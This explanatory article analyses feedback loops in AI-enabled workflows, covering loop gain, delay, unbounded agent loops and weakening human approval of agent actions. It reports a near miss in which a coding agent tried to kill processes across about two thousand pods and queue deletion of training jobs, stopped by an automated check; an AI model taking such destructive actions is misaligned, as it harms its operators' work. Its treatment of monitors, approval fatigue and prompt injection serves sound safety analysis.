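# Feedback loops and failure modes in AI-enabled automated workflows

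## AI-driven workflows, feedback loops and the vocabulary of accidents

An automated workflow is a chain of software steps that runs without a person carrying out each one. In a payroll run, for example, a program reads the hours worked, computes the pay and sends the transfers to the bank. A workflow is AI-enabled when an AI model carries out or chooses at least one step, such as sorting complaints, drafting a reply or choosing which program to run next. Many such workflows contain feedback loops, in which a step's output later affects its own input. A loop can let a later check correct an earlier mistake, but it can also repeat work endlessly, spread an error or keep a system overloaded long after the original fault is gone.

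*Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a workflow as a graph. Each node is a step, which can be a model call, a tool, a router that selects the next branch, or a checkpoint where a person approves something. The edges pass data or control between steps, and the steps may also read and write shared state. In the payroll run, every edge points forward. Adding an edge from a later step back to an earlier one would create a loop.

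### What changes when a model decides a step

A fixed rule such as "if the disk is 90 percent full, delete the oldest logs" does the same thing every time. A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text it is given, and the software around it usually draws each token at random from the likely candidates. Two runs on the same input can therefore differ, so one successful test of a model is weaker evidence that it will work next time than it would be for a rule.

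Text can also act as both data and instruction. In a conventional database, a programmer can mark user input as data, and the database engine will then never execute it as a command. A language model offers no such guarantee. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (2025) writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'". The agency is concerned about prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a model will read, but text can act as an instruction even without an attacker. For example, a programmer might have written a log message for human colleagues that ends "restart the service if this persists". Once that message enters the model's context, the text the model is given when it produces its next output, it can influence what the model does.

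Finally, the model may choose the next step. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers, distinguishes workflows, which follow a path fixed in advance by code, from agents, in which the model directs the process. The term "AI-enabled workflow" covers both. Programs that change course while running are older than language models. *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (2026), a paper on scientific supercomputing, cites systems that use the results of one simulation to choose the next. Programmers wrote the decision logic for those systems beforehand, whereas an agent's next task depends on how the model interprets the last result.

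That flexibility introduces risks. Chen and colleagues point out that an agent that organises its work purely through prompts may loop, skip a required step or act before checking a precondition. *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (2026), which applies a design with fixed stages to customs codes, reports that practitioners credit such designs with lower variance, easier debugging and tighter cost control. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) therefore advises developers to start with a predefined workflow and move to an agent only when the task needs one.

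### The agent cycle

An agent is an AI model run repeatedly by software, called the harness, that lets the model call tools, read the results and choose its next action. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Most agents follow the same pattern of reading, deciding, acting and observing.

The harness assembles the context from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working environment and the user's request. The model takes this as input and outputs either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as running a command that lists the files in a folder. Because the model only outputs text, the harness executes the call, then appends the result to the context and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model outputs a message with no tool call. A single user request can take hundreds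 of tool calls.

An agent is a feedback loop by construction, and the model's own output ends the cycle, which affects how the agent can fail. The harness keeps running tools as long as the model keeps requesting them, unless a developer has set a fixed limit that the model's output cannot override, such as a maximum number of turns or a spending cap. Anthropic describes such stopping conditions as common practice.

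The context also accumulates. Whatever the model wrote earlier, including its mistakes, comes back as input on the next turn. Every model has a context window, a maximum amount of text it can handle at once, so the context cannot grow indefinitely. Bolin explains that when a Codex conversation passes a set length, the harness replaces the history with a shorter version. Late in a long run, the model may therefore be working from a condensed history.

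### Amplifying and correcting loops

An amplifying loop enlarges a deviation. In a crowded restaurant, each table talks louder to be heard over the others, which raises the noise that every table has to talk over. A correcting loop reduces a deviation. In a toilet cistern, a float opens the inlet valve when the water level drops and closes it as the water rises again. Engineers call the amplifying kind positive feedback and the correcting kind negative feedback. Negative feedback is usually the kind people want. A loop's strength depends on its loop gain, the factor by which one trip round the loop multiplies a deviation.

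Most loops in AI-enabled workflows are there because they help. A coding agent that runs the tests, checks which ones failed and edits the code again will fix errors that a single attempt would have left in. In another pattern, one model call drafts an answer and another criticises it, over repeated rounds. Anthropic recommends this for tasks where the criteria are clear and revision measurably improves the result, such as literary translation.

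Removing a feedback loop can also cause harm. The *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas's guide to a method of hazard analysis, describes a flight simulator in Graz whose pedals kept breaking, although the same pedals held up in the real aircraft. In a real aircraft, pilots feel the nose dip slightly as they come to a stop. The simulator's software left out the dip, so pilots braked longer and harder than they needed to. Restoring this feedback was a better remedy than strengthening the pedals, which would have treated only the symptom.

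Even a helpful loop needs an exit condition. Chen and colleagues' main example is a research workflow in which a verification step always sent the work back to the analysis step, with no path to the end. One run cost $47,000, where a bounded run should have stayed under $50. Adding a verification step was sensible, and each step was well formed on its own.

### An invented example: the on-call agent

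The following example and its numbers are invented. A web shop runs its checkout on ten servers. Monitoring software measures how long the checkout page takes to load, how many requests fail and how busy the servers are, and it raises an alert when one of these figures crosses a threshold. The alert starts an on-call agent, which does the first part of what used to be a night engineer's job. The agent can read logs and metrics. It can also propose changes to how many servers run, how long a server waits for the database before giving up, and how many times it tries again.

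A second language model, the reviewer, reads each proposed change along with the agent's written reason for it, and either approves the change or returns it with comments. A deployment tool applies whatever the reviewer approves. A few minutes later the effect shows up in the metrics, which the agent reads before its next step. No person is watching this process unless the agent or the reviewer pages a human engineer.

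The set-up is plausible. OpenAI's own engineering teams use Codex for tasks that include triaging on-call issues, according to ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works*.

One afternoon the checkout page takes four seconds to load instead of one. The agent reads the alert, finds the servers busy and proposes increasing their number from ten to twelve. The reviewer approves. Five minutes later the page loads in 1.2 seconds, and the agent closes the alert. The loop has corrected a deviation, as the shop intended.

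Suppose instead that applying new settings restarts the servers, and that each restart slows the checkout for several minutes. The agent reads the metrics during the restart, finds the page slower than before and proposes a larger change, which causes another restart. The steps and the connections between them are the same as before, but the loop now amplifies the slowdown.

*Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) defines a well-specified loop as having five parts: a trigger, a goal, an execution phase, a verification step that actually checks the result, and a stopping rule. The shop has the first three. For verification, it relies on metrics that may arrive too early to mean much. Its stopping rule is weaker still, because the agent stops when, by its own judgment, the alert is resolved, and there is no limit on how many changes it may make in an hour.

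### Complexity and coupling

After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow developed two terms for how the parts of a system depend on one another. Interactive complexity is the potential of parts to interact in unplanned ways that operators cannot see or quickly understand; Perrow calls systems with little of it linear. Tight coupling is dependence so close that a change in one part quickly affects others, with little slack to absorb it. Perrow (2001), in the encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, plots a range of systems on these two axes. A post office is linear and loosely coupled because the mail moves through known stages and a sack can wait until the next day. An assembly line is in the same quarter of the chart, since a failure in the middle will not interact unexpectedly with one near the end. A university is complex but loosely coupled.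 Its parts affect each other in many unexpected ways, but someone can stand in for an absent teacher, and a dean can delay or retract a mistaken decision. A nuclear plant is complex and tightly coupled, and at Three Mile Island four separate failures combined within the first thirteen seconds, according to an Ohio University *Book Review* of Perrow's *Normal Accidents*.

The remaining corner, linear and tight, is for systems like dams, where operators can fully understand a failure and still be unable to contain it. Perrow's own chart puts the assembly line on the loose side. Some accounts, including *Can software learn from nuclear power?*, a software engineer's essay on Perrow's book, place it with dams instead, which is understandable because a stopped station soon holds up its neighbours.

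A system's place on the chart can change. Perrow notes that air traffic control became less tightly coupled once separation rules and narrow routes were technically feasible. He lists feedback loops, indirect information and limited understanding among the marks of a complex system. The definitions do not depend on his further claim that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled.

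### Failure, hazard, incident and accident

Ladkin quotes a 1995 book by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, which defines a failure as the inability of a component or system to perform its intended function for a specified time and under specified conditions. This definition suits a pump or a hard disk better than a language model, because calling an output a failure requires a specification of what the model should have produced, and there is often none for free text.

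Even when a failure is obvious, its cause can be hard to identify. If the on-call agent's tool calls keep returning errors, the agent may be repeating a call without using the error message, or an outside service may have changed its interface. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) label the first an agentic failure and the second a non-agentic one. They label a failure mixed when the agent and its surroundings jointly cause it.

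A hazard is a system state that can lead to a loss under unfavourable conditions, and it need not involve a failure. Suppose the on-call agent cuts the shop from ten servers to three at four in the morning, when three are plenty, and nothing raises the number again before the evening rush. Every component works and no customer has noticed a problem, but the shop is in a hazardous state from the moment evening traffic could arrive. Conversely, a broken disk that holds only old logs is a failure but not a hazard to taking orders.

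An accident is an undesired and unplanned event that results in at least a specified level of loss. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, counts property damage, pollution and mission failure as losses, as well as injury. Someone has to specify the level, which for the shop might be an hour without orders. Software teams use "incident" for any unplanned disruption that someone has to deal with, so an accident is an incident whose loss reached the specified level. Perrow instead separates the two by how far the damage extends. He calls an event an incident if it is confined to a single part or unit, such as a valve or a steam generator, and an accident if it disrupts a subsystem or the whole plant. An analyst who compares incident counts from different sources should check which meaning each source uses.

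An accident can happen without a failure. Leveson and Thomas describe a day when Washington state's car ferries came to a standstill. A local rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. When drivers parked on the ferries and switched off their engines, the ferries' movement triggered the devices, which worked as designed and disabled the cars. The cars then blocked the decks until enough tow trucks arrived.

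## Finding the loops and estimating whether they settle or grow

The loops that surprise a workflow's designers are usually ones nobody planned, such as the one in which the on-call agent's restarts slow down the page it is trying to speed up. An analyst therefore needs a way to search for loops and to estimate roughly whether each one settles or grows over many rounds.

### Drawing controllers, actions and feedback

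A control diagram has a place to show how a step's effects come back, which is easy to leave out of a flowchart. It divides the system into controllers, which make decisions and issue commands, and the processes they control. Each arrow from a controller to a process represents an action the controller can take, and each arrow back represents a piece of feedback, meaning anything the controller learns about the process. Any path that follows the arrows back to its starting point is a feedback loop.

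Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, drew a diagram of this kind for a chatbot that recommends hiking trails, as part of the hazard analysis method STPA. The original application had few controllers beyond the developers' standing instructions to the model. They added user feedback and a monitoring dashboard, and their diagram also included the data scientists who change the model or its prompt. They then noticed that nothing in the design ensured that an operator would check the dashboard regularly, or keep checking it once the notifications became tiresome. A feedback arrow is worth drawing only if someone reads the information and can act on it.

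For the web shop, the controllers are as follows.

| Controller | What it controls | Its actions | Its feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-call agent | The shop's servers and settings | Propose changes | Metrics, logs, the reviewer's comments |
| Reviewer | The agent's proposals | Approve or return | The proposal and the agent's written reason |
| Human engineer | The agent, the reviewer and the shop | Take over, pause the agent, change the settings | Pages from the agent or the reviewer |

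The right-hand column has two gaps. The reviewer gets no metrics, so it has no information about whether a change it approved made the page faster or slower. The engineer gets information about the process only from the two models they are supposed to supervise.

### Six channels for a return path

An analyst can find loops missing from the drawing by tracing each output of each step to whoever or whatever reads it next, and continuing until the trail ends or loops back. In AI-enabled workflows, it can loop back through six channels: the model's own context, stored memory, tools and the outside world, other agents, shared capacity, and people. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) partly overlaps with this list, treating memory, learning, interaction and tool use as parts of one dynamical system.

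The context is the quickest channel for feedback because the model's output becomes part of its input on the next turn. This loop closes within seconds and ends when the run ends.

Stored memory outlasts the run, so it can affect later decisions. Suppose the shop lets the agent keep a file of notes on past incidents. A note from March that "adding servers fixed it" can shape a decision in June, and the June logs won't show where the note came from. You can find such loops by listing everything the workflow both writes and reads, including notes, tickets, caches and code. In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) examined 385 faults from 40 open-source agent projects and found that the complexity of managing state was one of the root causes. They also found recurring patterns that linked faults in data, software dependencies and stored state to symptoms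 in other components. Their method identifies faults, symptoms and causes that tend to occur together, so it cannot prove that one led to another.

The shop deliberately built its loop through tools and the outside world by letting the agent read the metrics after each change. Such a loop can also run through another company, as when the program that sets the shop's prices reacts to a competitor's program that is reacting to the shop.

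The on-call agent and its reviewer form a loop through other agents, since the reviewer's comments shape the next proposal, which shapes the next comments. Aviation has longer experience with automated systems that affect one another. *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025) summarises a re-analysis of eighteen aviation incidents and accidents. The re-analysis found that automation that supplies information can affect automation that controls the aircraft, both directly and indirectly, and that one automated system can hide another's misbehaviour. None of those systems was a language model, so applying the findings to AI agents is an inference.

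Components that share capacity can form a loop without sending each other messages. If the agent's log searches run on the same database as the checkout, a thorough diagnosis slows the checkout page, which prompts more diagnosis. Shared machines can also let a session affect work outside its own workflow. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a near miss in which the company's coding agent tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (units of running software on a cluster) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. An automated check flagged the commands before they ran.

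People can also be part of a feedback loop. Customers who reload a slow page add to the load that made it slow. An engineer who has seen the agent handle fifty alerts well may stop reading its summaries, and a later mistake would then spread further than one made while the engineer was still reading them.

Software can search a workflow's declared graph for loops that lack a bound, as the next section explains. It will miss loops that run through a customer or a competitor, because the workflow's code doesn't describe them.

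### How loops change the order of steps and the distance between them

In the payroll run, the design fixes the order of steps, so an engineer can say in advance which step will be fourth. In the shop, the order depends on what earlier steps return. The agent might read the logs once or nine times, and the reviewer might see one proposal or six.

A small early difference can change which steps happen at all. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) reports a test on an agent that navigates websites. The experimenters removed the action the agent had chosen at its first step and ran the agent again. At the next step, the agent chose the same action in both runs in only 28 percent of cases, and over the following two steps the figure stayed between 22 and 27 percent. The overlap in wording between the pages reached in the two runs fell to about half. A test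 that covers one path through such a workflow gives little assurance about the others.

Steps that are far apart also start to affect each other. *Demystifying the Lifecycle of Failures in Platform-Orchestrated Agentic Workflows* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines 307 failures from ten workflows built on two low-code platforms. It defines the cause of each failure as the earliest step whose correction would have prevented it. In 32 percent of cases, the failure became visible at a different step from its cause, and in more than 10 percent, the two steps were over 40 percent of the workflow's length apart. When the cause was a step that routes the workflow, such as a branch, the share with a distant symptom rose to 45 percent.

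Nearly all of those failures came from the researchers' own test runs, and only two of the ten workflows were designed mainly as loops. The figures therefore measure how far effects travel, not how much loops add to that distance. But in a loop, investigators can no longer rely on looking only upstream of the symptom. If the shop's reviewer approves a badly chosen database timeout at noon, the slow checkout at one o'clock is both an effect of that approval and an input to the next one.

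The people involved move from doing a step to supervising it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. People made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what would count as finished, but 20 percent of the decisions about how to carry out the work. The agent took around ten actions per instruction on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. The average rose to about sixteen in sessions where the agent also did most of the planning.

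### What happens to approval with experience

Effective supervision of an agent depends on what people check, and that changes as they get used to the tool. For a long time, Claude Code required approval by default before running a command or modifying a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

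Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares users by their number of past sessions. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20 percent of the time, rising to over 40 percent by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5 percent of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9 percent among more experienced users. The company's explanation is that new users check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong.

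That reading is reasonable, and it would mean that experienced users are still supervising, but there are other explanations, some of which the company itself raises. Manual approval was the default, so part of the shift may just be people changing a setting. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more intervention. An interruption rate also doesn't measure whether people interrupted at the right moments. Across the company's wider customer base, people were involved in some way in 87 percent of the agent's tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on highly complex ones. The company regards these estimates as upper bounds.

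The evidence on individual approvals is much less comforting. According to Anthropic's August 2026 figures, users approved 97 percent of permission prompts. The company then hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 13.6 percent of these commands overall, about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. If each decision were independent, a reviewer would miss about five dangerous commands for each one caught at the 17 percent rate, and about nineteen at the 5 percent rate.

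The testers had nothing of their own at stake in the test environment, which may well have made them careless. Anthropic also published these figures to justify replacing most prompts with an automated classifier that blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Even so, the decline within a session is what one would expect from a feedback loop that runs through people. After many harmless requests, reviewers learn that reading them is a waste of time, so when a bad one arrives they are less likely to catch it.

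More hopefully, users in the same data rejected 39 percent of plans when the agent presented a whole plan for approval. People evidently do push back when a decision is worth reading, which is an argument for asking them less often and about larger things.

Since August 2026, new sessions on several Claude Code plans use the classifier by default, and return to manual approval if it blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. The person now monitors the classifier, which monitors the agent. Woods observes that in aviation, people who monitor automation that monitors other automation need to see different things than before. A record of what the reviewer approved and what the page did next would help the shop's engineer.

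### The arithmetic of loop gain

Once an analyst has a list of loops, the next job is to estimate what each will do if it keeps running. Let x(t) be the deviation in round t. A simple model of a loop is

x(t+1) = g·x(t) + d

where g is the loop gain and d is a disturbance that enters afresh in every round. In the shop, x could be the number of seconds by which the checkout page exceeds its normal loading time. Suppose heavy traffic adds 0.6 seconds every round and half of the previous excess carries over, so that g = 0.5. Starting from zero, the excess goes 0.6, 0.9, 1.05, 1.125 and so on, closing in on 1.2 seconds.

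Once x settles, it has the same value on both sides of the equation, so x = g·x + d. Solving for x gives a settling level of d/(1−g) for any gain from 0 up to but not including 1. At g = 0.9, the same 0.6-second disturbance makes x settle at 6 seconds, ten times the disturbance, which can ruin the checkout even though the loop is stable.

At a gain of exactly 1, none of the excess fades, so it rises by 0.6 seconds every round. Above 1, it grows exponentially. With g = 1.1, the excess is about 9.6 seconds after ten rounds and 34 seconds after twenty. The formula d/(1−g) then gives minus 6 seconds, which the loop will never reach, so an analyst has to check the gain before using the formula.

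Watching the first few rounds is a poor substitute for estimating the gain. After four rounds, a loop with a gain of 0.9 has reached 2.1 seconds and one with a gain of 1.1 has reached 2.8, and any noise in the metrics would make the two hard to tell apart. After twenty rounds, they have reached 5.3 and 34 seconds.

When a deviation passes through several steps in a loop, the loop gain is the product of the factors at each step, so two rules that are sensible on their own can together create a runaway loop.

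### Two booksellers and a book about flies

In 2011 a member of biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory went on Amazon to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology. Two sellers were offering new copies, and the cheaper one cost $1,730,045.91. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* describes how Eisen watched the prices over the following days and worked out the rules behind them. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new price.

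The product of the two multipliers is about 1.268, so each daily round raised both prices by about 27 percent, and they doubled roughly every three days. Eisen's figures fit this closely. Bordeebook's copy initially cost 1.270589 times $1,730,045.91, or about $2,198,177. Two rounds raise that to $3,536,674, and Eisen recorded $3,536,675.57. Another eight rounds give about $23,698,700. The price actually peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April, and rounding in the multipliers can explain the difference.

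The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because somebody had noticed, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97, again 1.270589 times profnath's price. If both sellers had left their programs running, the price would have returned to its peak in 51 days.

Both rules were reasonable on their own. Undercutting its rival very slightly made profnath's copy the cheapest. Eisen guesses that bordeebook did not own the book and would have bought profnath's copy to fill an order, which would explain the markup. Against a competitor with a fixed price, either program would have set one price and stayed there. The gain of 1.268 came from the two rules together, so neither seller could have found it by testing its own program alone.

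The programs followed simple rules, with no sign of an AI model in either. They lacked a bound on the prices they produced, which Eisen called a "built-in sanity check". A gain below 1 would not have been enough on its own to keep prices sensible. If both sellers had undercut each other at 0.9983, the product would have been 0.9966 and the price would have halved about every 204 rounds on its way towards zero. Such a loop settles in the equation's terms, but at a price too low for any bookseller.

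### Why delay can destabilise a correcting loop

If the controller in a correcting loop acts on current information, x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t), where k is the strength of the correction. This is the earlier equation with g = 1 − k and no disturbance. A controller with k = 1.1 overcorrects a little, so a deviation of 1 becomes −0.1, then 0.01, then practically nothing. Without delay, the loop settles for any k between 0 and 2.

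Now suppose that the controller works from a reading that is one round old:

x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t−1)

The table starts with a deviation that has stood at 1 for two rounds before the correction begins.

| Round | k = 0.2, delayed | k = 0.5, delayed | k = 1.1, delayed | k = 1.1, no delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.50 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
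| 3 | 0.60 | 0.00 | −1.20 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.44 | −0.25 | −1.09 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.32 | −0.25 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| 6 | 0.23 | −0.13 | 1.43 | 0.00 |
| 7 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.00 |
| 8 | 0.12 | 0.06 | −0.40 | 0.00 |

At k = 0.2 the deviation fades smoothly. At 0.5 it overshoots, swings back and dies away. At 1.1 the swings grow, although the same correction works almost at once when the information is current. In round 2 the deviation has nearly gone, but the controller still uses the full deviation from round 1 and subtracts 1.1 again.

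The exact boundaries come from solutions of the form x(t) = zᵗ, where z is a fixed factor per round. Substituting this into the equation gives z² − z + k = 0. Up to k = 0.25, both solutions are real numbers between 0 and 1, so the deviation shrinks without oscillating. Above 0.25, the solutions are complex, so the deviation oscillates, and each round multiplies the size of the swings by the square root of k. The swings therefore shrink when k is below 1 and grow when it is above 1. For example, each round multiplies them by about 0.71 at k = 0.5 and by about 1.05 at k = 1.1.

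The longer the delay, the weaker the correction must be for the loop to settle. *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Itkin, 2026) derives a general limit on correction strength from a mathematical model of agents whose claims are checked late. When an uncorrected deviation would simply persist, as it does here, the limit for a delay of n rounds is 2·sin(π/(4n+2)). The limit is 1 for a delay of one round, 0.618 for two and 0.28 for five.

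A loop's delay should be counted in rounds, not minutes. If the on-call agent acts every minute on metrics that are five minutes old, its delay is five rounds, and removing half of the visible excess each time will make the checkout swing more and more widely. If it makes the same correction every ten minutes, after the effect of the last one has shown up in the metrics, the excess halves each time. Waiting longer between corrections is often the easiest way to fix such a loop.

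Delays also change with load. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a control-engineering survey, treats a model's response time as a delay in the loop and a timeout as a lost signal. If the shop's reviewer takes longer to answer when many agents are using the same model service, a loop that settled in a quiet week could start to oscillate in a busy one.

The arithmetic is exact for the equation, but nobody has shown that ordinary fact-checking between language models follows the equation. In an exploratory analysis, Itkin tested groups of models on numerical estimates, with an outside program computing the corrections, and found that errors varied more at the longer delay in five of six models. A separate study with 400 factual questions could not determine whether delay raised or lowered the variation in errors, largely because the models often declined to answer.

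### Why a language model has no constant gain

The bookseller's program always multiplied the price by 1.270589, but a language model has no fixed multiplier. How strongly its output responds to a change in its input depends on the instruction, the text so far and the settings, all of which can change during a run.

The instruction alone can decide whether a loop settles. Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, fed a model's output back to it again and again. When the instruction was to paraphrase the text, successive versions grew more alike and settled around a stable meaning. When the instruction was to negate it, the same model never settled. (The measurements concern similarity of meaning. A loop can settle very neatly on something false.)

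Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, shows mathematically where the variation comes from. Language models represent each token as a list of numbers, its embedding. Jones fed models the probability-weighted average of the embeddings of all possible next tokens, which makes the loop smooth enough to differentiate. The derivative, which is the gain for very small changes, is a product of three factors:

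(1/T) × Σ × J

T is the temperature, a setting that controls how evenly the probability is spread over the likely tokens. Σ measures how widely the candidate tokens' embeddings are spread, weighted by their probabilities, and J is the response of the network's internal state to its input. When one token is almost certain, Σ is close to zero and a small change in the input makes almost no difference, but when two tokens are nearly tied, the same change can alter which one is more likely. Each new token changes the probabilities for the next one, so the gain changes as the loop runs.

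In models of many sizes, Jones could move the loop between endless repetition and chaos by changing the temperature or by adding a fixed push to the model's internal state. In the chaotic condition, even rounding errors affected the text. In the smallest model, changing how requests were grouped for processing changed the text in 173 of 192 chaotic loops, but in only 7 of 192 repeating ones. Ordinary agents are a different system because they feed chosen words back into a growing context, so these results explain why gain varies but don't give its value for any particular workflow.

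### Measuring gain by perturbation

Nobody can read a loop's gain off a model's specification, but one can disturb the loop slightly and see whether the disturbance grows or shrinks. Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026), in *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, did this with committees of five AI agents that debated policy questions for twenty rounds. They first removed every source of randomness, so that repeating a run gave an identical result. Then they reworded or reformatted the question without changing its meaning. The committees' preferences still drifted apart over the rounds, and the final recommendation often changed. Decisions were usually less fragile when the agents judged without debate, which suggests that the feedback amplified the small changes.

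To measure the drift, the researchers fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the distance between runs in each round. A slope of λ corresponds to an average growth factor of e^λ per round. In ordinary commercial deployments, where even identical runs diverge, the slope for one scenario was 0.0221 with five copies of the same model, or about 2 percent growth per round, and 0.0947 with a mixture of models, or about 10 percent. Over the seventeen rounds of the fit, the first rate increases the distance by about half and the second increases it fivefold. Giving the members of the mixed committee separate roles lowered the slope to 0.0519, although roles had raised it in the committee of identical models. Adding the separate effects of mixing models and assigning roles would therefore not have predicted the combined result. Letting the agents see fewer earlier arguments lowered the slope in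 all four scenarios tested.

These slopes from identical runs mix the growth of old differences with new randomness entering in every round, so reading them literally overstates the gain. Including undisturbed runs as a baseline corrects for this. Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, inserted passages of 5 to 400 tokens into loops of thirty steps. With the largest dose, about 67 percent of loops ended in a different group of texts from their undisturbed twins. But two undisturbed twins also ended in different groups about 35 percent of the time, so the inserted text accounted for at most 32 of those 67 percentage points.

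Kaplanski also tested whether the loop stayed where an insertion had pushed it. When the model could see only the latest 12,000 characters, a 400-token insertion kept the loop away from its original group until the end in about 36 percent of runs. With the full history available, that share passed 50 percent at around 400 tokens and levelled off at 75 to 80 percent by 1,500 tokens. The memory rule therefore changes how long a disturbance lasts, even with the same model and text. The experiments used small models that are now old, so the method is more useful today than the percentages.

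*ReplayRCA* (2026) describes a stricter comparison for agents that use tools. The software restores the environment to the moment before a chosen action, substitutes a different action and lets the same agent continue. As a placebo, it also replays the original action from the same moment and lets the agent continue with fresh randomness. The difference in outcomes between the two sets of runs is the effect of the action. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a related method, in which the agent chooses again at one step and the software measures how far the range of outcomes shifts.

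The web shop could measure its own loop on a test copy. It would start fifty runs from a saved state and another fifty from the same state with a small backlog of requests added, which makes the checkout 0.2 seconds slower. If the second group is on average 0.1 seconds slower than the first after one round, the gain is about 0.5; if it is 0.3 seconds slower, the gain is about 1.5. The shop should also compare the spread within each group, because a disturbance that pushes some runs up and others down can leave the average unchanged.

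A single figure would hold only for the conditions of the test. The agent may respond in proportion to a small backlog but restart everything when the backlog is large, and a result from a quiet night is little evidence of what happens in the evening rush. So the shop would have to repeat the test with different backlogs and levels of traffic, over several rounds, and again whenever it changes the model, the prompt or what the agent can remember.

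## Repeated work and overload that outlasts its cause

A loop's gain is not enough to predict when the loop will end. If one model drafts a text and another criticises it, they may make all the important changes in three rounds, then continue with trivial edits for three hundred more. Each extra round adds the cost of two model calls.

### Agents that do not stop

Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, define an infinite agentic loop as a feedback path that keeps triggering costly steps, such as model calls, tool calls or handovers to another agent, or keeps enlarging stored state, without an effective limit. "Infinite" refers to the lack of an effective limit in the code. Such a loop may still end in every run, but only because the model, a tool or an outside service happens to return a result that stops it.

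Their main example comes from an open-source project called bisheng. Each model response carries a label, `finish_reason`, which records why the model stopped writing. The value "tool_calls" means that the model requested a tool. The code keeps calling the model as long as `finish_reason` is "tool_calls" or missing. When the model requests a web search, the code appends the request to the message history and sends the longer history back. As in any agent cycle, the model's output ends the loop, but this code sets no limit on the number of calls or the running time.

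Each round costs more than the last because the history it sends keeps growing. If every round adds 2,000 tokens, the hundredth round sends 200,000 tokens, and the hundred rounds together send about 10 million.

Other cases look like ordinary defensive programming. In LiteRAG, a planner requests a plan from a model and retries whenever the answer is malformed or rejected, with no limit on attempts. An example assistant from NVIDIA handles an empty answer by adding "Respond with a real output" to the conversation and trying again, also without a limit. These retries would fix an occasional bad answer but wouldn't help if the model returned bad answers consistently.

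Most agent frameworks, the libraries that developers use to build agents, offer a maximum number of turns or a similar limit. Developers can leave the setting out, disable it or apply it to the wrong loop. Suppose the web shop allows its on-call agent 20 turns to prepare a proposal. Each time the reviewer returns a proposal with comments, the agent gets another 20 turns to prepare a new one. Every proposal stays within the limit, but the number of proposals is unlimited, so the two models can keep exchanging proposals and comments all night.

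### How IAL-SCAN looks for a missing bound

Searching a program for `while` statements would miss many of these loops. In the framework LangGraph, a developer can create a loop by declaring an edge from a later step to an earlier one, and the framework then repeats the steps. Hou and colleagues therefore built IAL-SCAN, which analyses an agent's source code without running it.

IAL-SCAN first translates the code into a common vocabulary of loops, model calls, tool calls, state updates, exits and limits. Its rules for eight frameworks let it recognise model calls and handovers under each framework's own names. It then builds a graph from these elements and looks for groups of steps in which every step can lead to every other. It keeps a group if an agent can reach it and if repeating its steps costs money or enlarges the state.

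Next, IAL-SCAN identifies what decides whether the loop continues, which might be a fixed counter, the model's output, a tool's result or an error. It then checks whether a limit covers the whole repeated path. A turn limit on an inner agent doesn't limit the outer loop that keeps restarting it, so IAL-SCAN would flag the web shop's arrangement. Finally, a language model reads the doubtful cases and can discard some of them but cannot add any.

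### What the scan found and missed

Hou and colleagues ran IAL-SCAN on 6,549 public Python projects that use language-model agents. The code analysis produced 340 candidates in 264 projects, and the language model cut these to 74. Two of the researchers read the code for each and confirmed 68 infinite agentic loops in 47 projects. The other six were loops that did have a limit, but in an unexpected place, such as a framework's default of three iterations. Of the 68 confirmed loops, 17 were unbounded retries, 16 were repeated tool calls and 14 were agent conversations with no turn limit.

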